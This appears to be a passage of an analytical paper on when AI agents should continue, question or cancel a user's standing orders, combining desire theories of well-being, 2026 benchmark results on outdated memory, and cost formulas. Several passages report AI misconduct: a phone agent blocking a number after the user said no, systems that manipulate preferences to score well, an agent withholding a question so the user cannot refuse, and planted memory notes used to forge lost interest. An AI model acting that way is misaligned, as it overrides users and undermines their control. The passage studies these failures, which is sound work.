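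Rosa's case differs from an advance directive because the agent can ask her what she wants now. People argue about Margo because nobody can ask the woman who gave the directive. Dresser observes that competent people can build their changed ideas into new decisions, and that incompetent patients lose this opportunity. Rosa is competent, but if she has forgotten the order, she won't think to reconsider it. The agent could remind her by sending a message.

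*New VSED Advance Directive*, which concerns directives to withhold food and drink in advanced dementia, distinguishes revoking a directive from wanting a drink. To revoke it, a person must understand what they are revoking. A gambler who asks at two in the morning for his gambling block to be lifted does understand this, so nobody can dismiss his request as they might dismiss one from a patient with dementia. It is unclear whether he has changed his mind about gambling or just wants to bet tonight, but he could probably say which by the next afternoon.

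The comparison does hold for a user who develops dementia while an order is running. Suppose a man told his agent to support a library every month, even if he became demented and stopped caring about books. Dworkin's argument would favour continuing. It would not if the man had never thought about dementia, because Dworkin requires an actual decision made with the circumstances in mind, rather than a guess based on the man's lifelong habits.

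### Orders that were only a means

The debate about lasting desires has little bearing on Rosa's course renewals, which were only a means to learning Japanese. Choo notes that desire theorists usually don't count desires for mere means, because well-being concerns what is good for a person in itself. The payments therefore had no value of their own, even in February when she was keen.

A payment can become useless even when the user's goal hasn't changed. Suppose that in June Rosa still wants to learn Japanese, but her library starts offering the same course free. Her order isn't stale in the sense used so far, because she hasn't abandoned her goal, but each renewal wastes as much money as if she had. An agent that asked only whether she still wanted to learn Japanese would keep paying. The husband's payments could also be wasted if his wife moved to a different care home and the money kept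 going to the old one.

A user may also abandon a goal but come to value the means to it for another reason. Rosa gives up on learning Japanese, but she has grown fond of the people in her Tuesday class and would be sorry to stop going. An agent that has recorded only her original purpose might cancel lessons she enjoys.

### What an agent could record when the order is given

A saved prompt often records what the user asked for but not why. The agent could also record the purpose and, while the user still has the goal, ask Parfit's question in plain words: "If you lose interest in this, should I carry on?" The table gives possible answers for three of the orders discussed here.

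| Entry | Rosa's course | Payments for a wife's care | Block on gambling sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn Japanese | To keep her well looked after | To stop him losing his wages |
| If the user stops caring | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| If the user asks to end it | Stop at once | Stop at once | Stop if he asks again two days later |
| What would make it pointless | She can get the lessons free | She moves to another home | He no longer feels any urge to bet |

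The two-day wait is a compromise. It gives the gambler time to recover from a bad evening but still lets him end the arrangement, as most people think someone of sound mind should be able to. He would have to agree to the wait when he sets up the block. If the agent imposed it later, it would be substituting its own judgement for his.

Few people will answer four questions to schedule a morning news summary. For small orders, the agent could note the purpose from the conversation and assume that an order for something the user wants for their own use or enjoyment holds only while they still want it. It shouldn't treat an order as binding unless the user has said it is, for the reason Dworkin gives about guesses from habit. If an order will spend money for months, or other people will come to depend on it, asking one extra question in January seems worthwhile.

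The answers may be wrong. Rosa might say in January that she wants the place in Japan whatever happens, because she can't imagine not wanting it. An entry that reads "stop if she loses interest" is useful in July only if the agent can find out that she has.

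## Whether an AI agent can tell that a user's goal has changed

One proposal is for the agent to work out what Rosa wants now and act on that. It would treat her January order as evidence of what she wanted then, consider whatever it has learned since, and pay for the July lessons only if it concluded that she still wanted to learn Japanese. American agency law already has a similar rule for a human assistant, whose authority ends once he should reasonably conclude that Rosa would no longer agree.

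This works only if her change of mind leaves some trace that the agent can see. The agent must then connect that trace with an order it has carried out for months, and act on the connection when the payment is due, even if nothing that day prompts it to. It must also leave unchanged the orders of users who have gone quiet for other reasons. In 2026, several research groups tested how well language models, which do the reasoning inside these agents, keep up with changes in users' circumstances or wishes.

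### Remarks that undercut an earlier one

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without denying it. In the main example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day and asks about gear. Months later, he says he has broken his leg and asks how to recover. He doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should no longer suggest it. The researchers hid each pair of conversations in a long history of unrelated chat.

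They then tested each model in three ways. They asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. They asked for a bike maintenance plan, saying he rides every day, and the model passed only if it rejected that premise. Finally, they asked for a commute plan for the week without mentioning the bike or his leg, to see whether the model would account for the injury.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the model has to infer that a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the bike. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

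| System | Same fact: direct question | Same fact: old fact presupposed | Same fact: open request | Knock-on: direct question | Knock-on: old fact presupposed | Knock-on: open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
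| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the general models. When the two remarks concerned the same fact, it recognised the change 92 percent of the time if asked directly, but only 30 percent of the time if the request was worded as though the old fact were still true. Standing instructions are closer to the second case. Rosa's order to renew the course depends on an assumption made in January, and nobody asks the agent on payment day whether it still holds. The agent might pay for her lessons even if it would answer correctly, when asked, that she has given up Japanese. The comparison is loose, since the requests in the test state the old fact outright and Rosa's order only implies it.

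CUPMem, in the last row, is the researchers' own memory design, which reviews old records when new information arrives rather than when a request depends on them. After each conversation, a language model searches for older records that the new information might affect, including records on other subjects. It decides whether to keep each one, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the matter as unsettled. The system then bases its answers only on records that are still current. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent, but on open requests the model still scored well below Gemini.

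Reviewing old records when new information arrives would suit standing instructions, because the agent could reconsider the course on the day it saw Rosa's email to her friend, weeks before the next payment. Other memory systems seldom did this. LightMem, the best of the existing ones tested, often retrieved the relevant old record when new information arrived, but marked only 3.3 percent of those records as needing an update.

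The cyclist's case also shows why an agent shouldn't simply delete what it marks as outdated. His plan for this week has changed, but his goal may be the same, since he hasn't lost interest in cycling and may be riding again by autumn.

Later models still have this difficulty. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran the same 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which passed 39.5 percent of the tests when it worked from a short selection of the user's history. They then listed what had changed in the user's life and checked each draft answer against each change. This can catch problems that a search for false statements would miss. For example, if a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, a draft might suggest outings near Seattle without ever stating that she lives there. With this check, and GPT-5.5 making the repairs, the score rose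 to 73.6 percent.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Rosa's case because it tests changes in what people want. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Given five options, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the answer that fitted the user's current preferences 52.8 percent of the time. The questions are hard partly because the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the user's history. Even so, every model picked the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models.

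### Changes the user announces

Stating a change helps, but models still make many mistakes when users openly revise their requests. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Minds* with a benchmark called IntentFlux. They took 125 tasks in coding, maths, databases, writing and tool use, and had a simulated user arrive at each one through a series of revisions. The user might ask for a program in one language and then switch to another, or add a constraint and later withdraw it. At the end, the user asked for the answer without restating the request.

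When the researchers gave the final version of each task in a single message, eight recent models got between 58 and 64 percent of the tasks fully right. In the hardest condition, which had the most revisions and withdrawals, they got between 18 and 26 percent fully right. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent.

Those conversations were also long, and length alone can make a model perform worse. The researchers therefore ran a control with the same number of turns, in which the user gave the whole task at the start and afterwards only confirmed that nothing had changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 in the conversations with revisions, so length explains little of the loss.

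The models were not necessarily still acting on withdrawn requests. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often left out a requirement the user had deleted, and that a common error in tool use was putting a new value in the wrong field. In a separate run, Gemini 3.5 Flash even did slightly better on the tool-use tasks as the number of changes grew.

Their partial repair, StateForge, keeps a list of the user's current requirements. After each message, a second model updates the list, removing whatever the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. This raised one model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model the correct final requirements raised the score only to 0.549, far below 0.778, so mistakes in the list explain only part of the loss. Simple recaps that used as many model calls and as much text did not do significantly worse than StateForge, so the list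 itself may not be what helps.

A list of this kind would be useful if Rosa asked in April for Korean lessons instead of Japanese ones. If she sends no message, the second model has no reason to remove anything.

Some of these weaknesses are shrinking as models improve. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, compared how models performed on single requests and in conversations where the user added details, revised them or switched tasks, six times in all. On software repairs, GPT-5.1's score fell from 72 percent to zero, often because it ran out of permitted tool calls, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 86 to 80. But on school maths, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99 to 80.5 percent, about as much as the scores of the two earlier versions.

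An agent may also learn of a change partway through a job. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) created InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding places on a map. By default, they interrupted the agent at 60 percent of the length of an uninterrupted run. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or retracted a detail. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing more than half of the corrected tasks within about fifteen further actions.

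Retractions made less difference to the final result. Agents that never received the message did much better than when they missed other kinds of change, probably because a result that meets an extra condition often satisfies the request without it. Agents that did hear about the retraction benefited mainly by finishing sooner. But users in these tests retract only details. If Rosa had merely stopped minding whether the residence programme was in Kyoto, the agent's job would be easier, but her change has made the job pointless.

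### How outdated records affect what agents do

An outdated record can do more damage when an agent acts on it than when it only affects an answer. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tools for issuing refunds, changing server settings and managing calendars. In some tasks, a user set a value and later revised it, and the agent then needed the latest version. With one common kind of memory, which searches past records for relevant passages, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30.

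In customer-support tasks, the researchers also planted outdated records at a rate of 30 percent, which lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points in a system that combined a store of facts with a search of past conversations. When users had revised something, the fact store worked better alone, because it overwrote old values that the search would bring back.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of a single outdated statement. They gave two models four short statements, including the current answer, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant statement with the outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B. The old answers often matched real-world facts and the new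 ones were invented, which may have made the models more likely to repeat the old ones.

In Rosa's case, the agent may have no newer statement. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested small Qwen3 models in that position, with an outdated value in memory and nothing current to correct it. The models followed the old value between 92 and 100 percent of the time, since they had little basis for doing otherwise.

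Hu and Ramachandran also supplied current information alongside the old note. The larger models ignored a note that was plainly old, but followed it much more often when it carried a later date than the current information. Recurring orders could cause a similar problem because each renewal creates a new record. The agent might treat its own payment on 1 July as newer evidence of what Rosa wants than an email from May in which she gave up Japanese. The larger models that companies use in their agents may make this mistake less often, but a developer could avoid the risk by storing the date Rosa last confirmed the order separately from the date of the last payment.

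### Users who send nothing

All these experiments give the agent evidence it could use to detect the change, except the one in which Hu and Ramachandran deliberately left it out. The cyclist mentions his leg, the new chief executive mentions her job, and the users in IntentFlux and InterruptBench state what they now want. But Rosa may stop caring about Japan without writing anything that suggests it, so a model could answer every question in these tests correctly and still renew her course in July.

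Two other benchmarks are closer to her situation. In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents watch for cars, houses or tickets while the user was away, and message them when something suitable appeared. In the harder cases, the user's wishes had changed by then. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 72 percent of these, and a smaller model the researchers had trained for the task completed 85 percent. But the researchers assumed that the user would reply at once to the agent's first follow-up and explain the change, and that the new wish would usually resemble the old one. They did not test users who had lost interest and ignored the follow-up.

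In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated users who changed their minds without fully announcing it. On retail tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded in 33 percent of cases after such a change, and the best agent that did ask succeeded in 62 percent. These users were still in the conversation and could answer. The researchers also analysed 16,596 sessions from a working agent service. Where their two judges agreed, 23.7 percent of sessions showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user wanted. That figure includes vague and mistaken requests, so it doesn't measure how many people silently abandon a goal.

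A direct test would follow real standing instructions for several months and then ask users which goals they had given up. Researchers could then count the abandoned goals the agent missed and the current goals it wrongly dropped. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a small study that shares one feature with this test, which is that users judged the results themselves. In it, 40 people used an assistant for two to three weeks and then labelled the preferences it had inferred about them.

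### What silence and habits can reveal

A user's silence is weak evidence that their goal has changed, because people delegate tasks to stop thinking about them. *Calm Agent* (2026) argues that a task should continue without the user having to keep the app open or a conversation going. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to find faults in agents from their conversations, lists an abrupt end to a session among the clearest signs of dissatisfaction. Both can be right, because someone who leaves in the middle of a conversation may have given up on it, while someone who leaves a background task running may just trust the agent.

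Lack of use is stronger evidence, at least for things people have to use themselves. If Rosa opens no lessons in June, that is some reason to doubt that she still wants the course. The strength of that reason depends on how many learners who still want the course also skip a month. Suppose 100 of 1,000 learners have given up by June, and 95 of them open no lessons that month. If a fifth of the other 900 also open none because they are away, ill or busy, that adds 180 inactive learners. Then only 95 of the 275 inactive learners, about 35 percent, have given up.

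A second empty month would help less than one might expect, because the same illness or busy period often explains both. If 90 of the learners who had given up and 90 of those who had not given up opened no lessons in either month, an inactive learner would have a 50 percent chance of having given up. These numbers are invented, but a company that runs language courses could estimate real ones by asking lapsed students whether they had given up.

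With many standing instructions, the agent has no usage to measure. People don't usually open an insurance policy every month, and a donor doesn't visit the food bank to collect anything. Rosa has nothing to do for the residence programme until she is accepted, because the agent fills in the forms. Her inactivity in June would therefore look the same whether or not she still wanted to go.

The agent could look instead at how she responds to its reports. If she read every update on the application in the spring but has opened none since May, she may have lost interest, or she may have learned that the updates rarely need her attention. If the programme asked her to choose between two start dates and she ignored several reminders, that would be stronger evidence that she had lost interest, because someone who wanted the place would have a reason to answer.

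Something a user does is usually better evidence of a changed goal than something the user fails to do. Rosa might sell her textbooks, or pay for a long holiday elsewhere during the programme. But an agent can still infer too much from an event. To make their benchmark realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again two weeks later. Only 17.5 percent of the experiences were followed by a large change in several of those preferences. By that measure, an agent that inferred such a change from every experience would be wrong more than four times in five. Interests can also fade over months without any particular event, and a study of this kind would probably miss that.

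A plain statement can have several explanations too. *CAPTURE* gives the example of a note in an assistant's records, from week six, that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in some meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. Someone else may also have planted the note, since text from web pages and shared documents can end up in an agent's memory. If agents cancelled standing instructions whenever they found signs of lost interest, someone could stop a payment or withdraw an application by forging such a sign.

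Agents also make mistakes when they infer users' wishes from their habits. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) reports failures by phone agents that were meant to learn users' routines and act on them unprompted. One missed a routine it should have started, and another opened a shopping app for a need it had made up. A third asked whether to act on a message from a contact with a new number, then blocked the number even though the user said no.

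### Privacy and the cost of dropping a live goal

An agent can't know in advance who will lose interest, so it would have to watch everyone. In the example above, it would monitor 900 people who still want their lessons to find 100 who don't. How intrusive this is depends on the records it uses. The course's own log of opened lessons reveals little that the school doesn't already know. Reading Rosa's email, calendar and purchases to save her 40 dollars a month would reveal far more.

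It might also reveal why Rosa stopped. People give up plans because of illness, debt or the end of a relationship, and losing interest in things they used to enjoy is a common symptom of depression. An agent that tracked fading interest across someone's life would be collecting something close to medical information. Sun and He warn that putting a sensitive change into words can entrench a wrong inference, and say that users still need ways to correct and delete what a system has concluded about them. Rosa could limit the intrusion when she gives the order, such as by letting the agent check her lesson log but not her messages.

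An agent that watches closely for changes can also wrongly drop a goal the user still has. An earlier version of Sun and He's system caught 97.5 percent of real changes in one set of tests, but it also judged between 5 and 58 percent of unchanged facts to be outdated, depending on the kind of case. The newer version reduced those false alarms to at most 5 percent and caught 87.5 percent of real changes. It still often asked users to confirm things, and the models that judged those questions rated most of them unnecessary.

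Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed change depends on the order. Let *p* be the probability that Rosa has abandoned the goal, *C* the cost to her of continuing if she has, and *L* the cost of stopping if she hasn't. If the agent can't ask her, and her money and plans are all that matter, it does better by stopping only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *C*)

For one month of the course, *C* is 40 dollars. If stopping by mistake would cost her the equivalent of 60 dollars in missed lessons and trouble, the agent should be more than 60 percent sure that her goal has changed before it stops. In the example, one or two empty months would not make it that sure. If she could rejoin the next day with only 20 dollars' worth of inconvenience, a probability of one third would be enough.

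Withdrawing the placement application requires much more certainty. Finishing it might cost her a 40-dollar fee, while withdrawing it by mistake could lose her a chance worth 2,000 dollars to her, so the agent would need to be about 98 percent sure that her goal has changed. Few patterns of unopened emails could justify that much confidence. With weaker evidence, the agent can still choose steps that are easy to undo. It could pause the course if the school lets her resume at the same price, or complete the application but wait for her reply before paying a non-refundable deposit.

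## What each view implies about asking before acting

Before a renewal, the agent could ask Rosa whether she still wants the course. Whether the question is worth her trouble depends on how likely she is to have given up, how much a wasted payment would cost her, and whether she still benefits from getting something she used to want. A simple rule combines these factors, and applying it to Rosa's course with invented numbers shows how much the dispute about old desires affects the result.

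### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that Rosa has abandoned her goal. In dollars, *B* is what a month of lessons is worth to her if she still wants them, *K* is the price, *H* is any further harm to her if she has come to dislike the course, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Views of well-being differ on *b*, the share of *B* that still counts as a benefit once the desire has gone. It is 0 on concurrentism and on Choo's no-future view, and 1 if an old desire keeps its full value.

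If the agent pays without asking, Rosa gains *B* − *K* if she still wants the lessons and *bB* − *K* − *H* if she doesn't. Now suppose the agent asks, she answers truthfully, and the agent stops if she says no. She still gains *B* − *K* if she wants the lessons, and she gains and loses nothing if she has given up. Either way the question costs her *c*. Asking is therefore better than paying when

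*p*(*K* + *H* − *bB*) > *c*

Suppose the lessons are worth 60 dollars to her and cost 40, a question takes 2 dollars' worth of her attention, and there is a 30 percent chance that she has given up the goal. Suppose also that, if she has, she would still attend out of habit and go on learning Japanese. Otherwise *b* would be 0 on every desire theory.

| Case | *b* | *H* | Expected saving from asking | Worth 2 dollars? |
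|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old desires count for nothing, Rosa is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Old desires count in full, Rosa is indifferent | 1 | 0 | −6 | No |
| Old desires count in full, Rosa dislikes the course | 1 | 30 | 3 | Yes |

The saving is negative in the middle row because if Rosa said no, she would lose lessons that, on this view, still benefit her by 20 dollars more than they cost. If she is indifferent, the break-even value of *b* is about 0.56, so the agent should ask unless an abandoned desire keeps more than that share of its value.

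The agent could also stop without asking. When *b* and *H* are 0, asking is better than stopping if (1 − *p*)(*B* − *K*) is more than *c*, which here means *p* is below 90 percent. Asking is better than paying if *p* is above 5 percent, so asking is the best choice when *p* is between 5 and 90 percent.

The price matters as much as the agent's doubt. If Rosa also had a 5-dollar newsletter and the same 30 percent chance of having lost interest in it, asking would save her only 1.50 dollars on average, so the agent should pay without asking. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent would ask about both. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that fixed thresholds like this ignore what is at stake. Their agent estimates how much an answer would improve its choice and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing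 games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the users in those tests had left details out of their requests, not stopped wanting what they had requested.

### Choosing a value for an old desire

Someone who accepts Dorsey's time-of-desire view need not set *b* at 1. Rosa's wish in January may have been conditional on her interest lasting, and if so, nothing remains to fulfil. If the chance that it was conditional is one half, *b* falls to 0.5, the expected saving is 3 dollars, and the agent should ask. Most orders for the user's own enjoyment are probably conditional in this way, so the theories disagree less about them than they appear to in the table.

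The agent should also set *b* to 0 if benefits to a person's past self give nobody a reason to act, a possibility Dorsey leaves open. This reasoning doesn't apply on the later-time view, because on that view the benefit occurs in July.

A developer may also be unsure which theory is right. One proposal is to act on the theory that seems most likely and ignore the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* objects that this can mean taking a 49 percent chance of doing something terrible for a slight benefit. In Rosa's case, the proposal would also make the agent's behaviour depend on whether the developer was 49 or 51 percent confident in concurrentism.

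The main alternative is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. This requires a common scale, which is hard to find for theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. But people who disagree about abandoned desires can agree that the lessons are worth 60 dollars to Rosa while she wants them. That agreement provides a common scale, so the developer can average *b* across the theories. The encyclopedia calls this a "common ground" approach. The essay *uncertainty and utilitarianism* similarly argues that comparison is easier when people are unsure only about what is good for a person, because they are still comparing amounts of the same thing.

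When a developer is equally confident in two theories, the one with more at stake determines whether the agent should ask. After the cost of the question, asking leaves Rosa 10 dollars better off if old desires count for nothing and 8 dollars worse off if they count in full. A developer who is evenly split should therefore have the agent ask. One who is 60 percent confident that old desires count in full should not, provided the January wish was certainly unconditional. If there is an even chance that it was conditional, *b* drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and asking becomes worthwhile.

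Some philosophers reject this approach because they think what we ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, regardless of how confident we are in them. That may be right, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a setting before anyone knows which principles are true.

### Careless answers and later corrections

Rosa might tap "yes" without reading the question. If she did this half the time when she had given up, the expected saving would fall from 12 dollars to 6, which is still more than the 2 dollars the question costs. Asking would stop being worthwhile only if she did this more than five times in six.

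*CAPTURE* assumes that answers are wrong equally often in both directions and that every mistake is equally bad. On those assumptions, always asking does better than never asking if the loss from asking plus the error rate of the answers is lower than the error rate of the agent's best guess. Rosa's case doesn't fit the second assumption, because a wasted payment costs her 40 dollars and a wrongly cancelled month costs her 20. With her numbers, asking is better than paying as long as fewer than about 38 percent of answers are wrong. *CAPTURE* gives no evidence on how accurate people's answers are.

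The agent can also learn from what Rosa does after it pays. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts a user's later correction as information that an action can produce, which weakens the case for asking first when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that Rosa has given up. If the payment is final, asking first saves her 4 dollars on average and is worth doing. But if the school refunds unwanted months, the agent could pay and send a receipt. If she would request a refund for nine in ten unwanted payments, and each request took 4 dollars' worth of effort, paying would cost her an average of 76 cents in waste and effort, less than a question would.

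### How often to ask about a monthly order

A yes in July doesn't show that Rosa will still want the course in December. Suppose that each month a fraction *r* of the users who still have a goal abandon it, and that the agent asks every *T* months. The questions cost each user *c*/*T* a month. During an interval, about *rT* of the users give up, on average halfway through, so each of them wastes about *T*/2 payments. If *b* and *H* are 0, the average waste is about *rKT*/2 a month. Asking more often raises the cost of the questions and lowers the waste, and the total is smallest when the two are equal:

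*T* = √(2*c* / (*rK*))

If 5 percent of users give up each month, the best interval between questions for Rosa's course is about 1.4 months. Since she pays monthly, the agent can ask before every payment or every other one. With these numbers, both options cost her 2 dollars a month. Asking every time costs 2 dollars in questions, while asking every other time costs 1 dollar in questions and, on average, 1 dollar in waste, because each payment made without asking has a 5 percent chance of wasting 40 dollars.

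Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the price. It is about 2.8 months for a 10-dollar subscription, twice as long as for the 40-dollar course. The interval also lengthens if old desires keep some of their value, because the loss from each stale payment is then *K* − *bB*. If *b* is 0.5, the interval for Rosa's course is also about 2.8 months. Once *b* reaches two thirds, stale payments no longer cause a loss.

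*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compares deciding when to check an agent's work to deciding how often to inspect railway track. It adapts the idea to agents that make mistakes during long tasks, where a late check can mean redoing many steps. In its model, the best time for a check depends on how likely each step is to go wrong and how long the user would take to find the error. Like a hidden fault, an abandoned goal keeps causing losses until someone finds it.

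The formula assumes people give up at a steady rate. But if most people who start a language course in January drop it within weeks, the agent should ask early and then less often. It would need records from many users to know this, because Rosa's own answers come too rarely to reveal a pattern.

### When no answer comes

Suppose Rosa doesn't reply before the payment is due, and let *q* be the chance that she has abandoned the goal, given her silence. The threshold for an agent that can't ask, *L* / (*L* + *C*), applies again. Here *L*, her loss if the agent stops by mistake, is *B* − *K*, or 20 dollars, and *C*, her loss if it pays by mistake, is *K*, or 40. With *b* and *H* at 0, the agent should therefore stop when

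*q* > 1 − *K*/*B*

The agent should stop paying for Rosa's course once the chance that she no longer wants it rises above one third, because the chance that she still wants it is then below *K*/*B*, which is two thirds. If the agent used two thirds as the threshold for abandonment, it would wrongly keep paying when the chance that she no longer wants the course was between one third and two thirds.

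Silence is weak evidence that Rosa has given up, but it may be enough to justify stopping. Suppose 70 percent of people who have given up ignore the question, as do 50 percent of those who haven't. If the chance that Rosa had given up was 30 percent before the agent asked, her silence raises it to 37.5 percent, and the agent should stop. If it was 5 percent, her silence raises it only to about 7 percent, and the agent should pay.

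The threshold is much higher when stopping could do serious damage. Suppose a hospital patient owes $1,000 in rent, and paying it is worth $5,000 to her because it lets her keep her home. Her agent should keep paying unless it is more than 80 percent likely that she no longer wants the flat. A theory that gives weight to old desires also raises the threshold. With *b* at 0.5, Rosa's agent should continue until it is more than two thirds likely that she has abandoned her goal.

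### Questions that bring the desire back

A question might change what Rosa wants as well as reveal it. She might read the message, remember how much she enjoyed her first lessons, and want to continue. According to concurrentism, a payment that would have done her no good would then benefit her. A concurrentist therefore has a reason to favour questions that revive desires, and a stronger reason to favour the most persuasive ones. Suppose that, if her interest revived, the lessons would be worth 20 dollars more to her than they cost. If a plain question had a 20 percent chance of reviving it and a sales pitch had an 80 percent chance, an agent that aimed only at her present satisfaction would send the pitch.

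*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem in systems trained to satisfy preferences. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If developers score each step by what Bob wants at that step, which is close to concurrentism, the highest-scoring plan over more than two steps is to convert him.

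Scoring everything by a person's original preferences, which is closer to the time-of-desire view, doesn't remove the problem. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation of Parfit's would-be poet case, a man named Derek longs to write poetry but will hate the life once he has it. A system that counted only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Likewise, an agent that served only Rosa's January wish would have a reason to talk her out of saying no.

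Carroll and colleagues compared eight such ways of scoring a system and found that each either encouraged influence people might not want or made the system too cautious to be very useful. One of the cautious methods allows the system to influence someone only if, under every set of preferences they might come to have, the person would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. That would stop the agent from talking Rosa back into the course, because while she is indifferent she would rather keep her 40 dollars. But it could also rule out help that most people would welcome.

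The desire theory itself offers users little protection against an agent that changes what they want. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) discusses the objection that, on this theory, replacing one of your desires with an equally strong one and satisfying that should be just as good for you as satisfying the original. If so, reviving Rosa's interest in Japan could be as good for her as helping with whatever has taken its place. Most people would object that Rosa should be the one to choose what she cares about.

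No wording of a question is perfectly neutral. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people about their preferences helps shape those preferences. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its survival rate than when they described the equivalent death rate. Rosa could likewise answer "Keep your place on the course?" differently from "Pay another 40 dollars?" Reminding her that she has already spent 240 dollars would exploit the sunk-cost effect, in which past spending makes people persist with things they would do better to stop.

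Plain questions seem to change behaviour very little, though. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in areas including shopping, health and blood donation, and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14 to 26 percent. A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), found a smaller average effect of 0.06 across 43 trials, and no effect in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

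These trials mostly concerned things people approve of, such as health checks and exercise. Wood and colleagues note that questions can reduce a behaviour among people who view it unfavourably. A short neutral message is therefore unlikely to revive many abandoned goals, and the greater risk is that a company writes the message to sell. If Rosa says she wants the course again, the agent should believe her and renew it. But it shouldn't treat the chance of reviving her interest as a reason to ask, or word the question to increase that chance.

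### When the agent already has permission

Someone who thinks an instruction holds until the user withdraws it would reject the starting point of these calculations. On this view, the agent needs to ask only if it has a reason to doubt the instruction, such as Rosa's email to her friend about cancelling.

If an agent doubts that it still has a user's permission, asking can be worthwhile even if the answer reveals nothing about the user's well-being. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) separates what a system is authorised to do from what it believes. An answer has value as information only if it changes one of these or affects the value of the system's later actions. For example, if the agent asks Rosa whether to continue her monthly gift to the food bank, a yes renews her permission and a no ends it, regardless of how the gift affects her well-being.

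The rule for asking already depends on permission, since it assumes that the agent stops when Rosa says no. (It doesn't suit a gambling block, where the user wanted the agent to resist a no at two in the morning.) If the agent didn't have to stop, and gave full weight to her old desires, it would have no use for her answer, because it would renew the course whatever she said, even though she is now indifferent to it. If it did have to stop, it would have a reason not to ask, since she might refuse something supposedly good for her.

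This is more troubling for the residence programme. Suppose the place would be worth 2,000 dollars to Rosa if she still wanted it, finishing the application costs 40 dollars, and asking her costs 2 dollars. If there is a 30 percent chance that she no longer wants the place, the break-even value of *b* is below 0.02. A developer with even 2 percent confidence that unconditional old desires count in full would then conclude, on grounds of benefit alone, that the agent should pay the fee without asking, because Rosa might say no.

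An agent that keeps quiet so that its user won't refuse is working around her. A defender of old desires can avoid this by treating Rosa's refusal as a decision she is entitled to make rather than a loss to prevent. The agent would then set *b* at 0 when deciding whether to ask, whatever the right theory of well-being is, and would ask about the fee once the chance that she had given up was more than 5 percent.

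## Expiry dates, reminders and renewals in use

The calculations about Rosa's course used invented figures, but real figures exist for some related cases. One experiment timed people who checked an agent's work partway through a task, and a study of card payments followed subscribers who suddenly had to choose whether to keep their subscriptions.

### Checking an agent's work partway through

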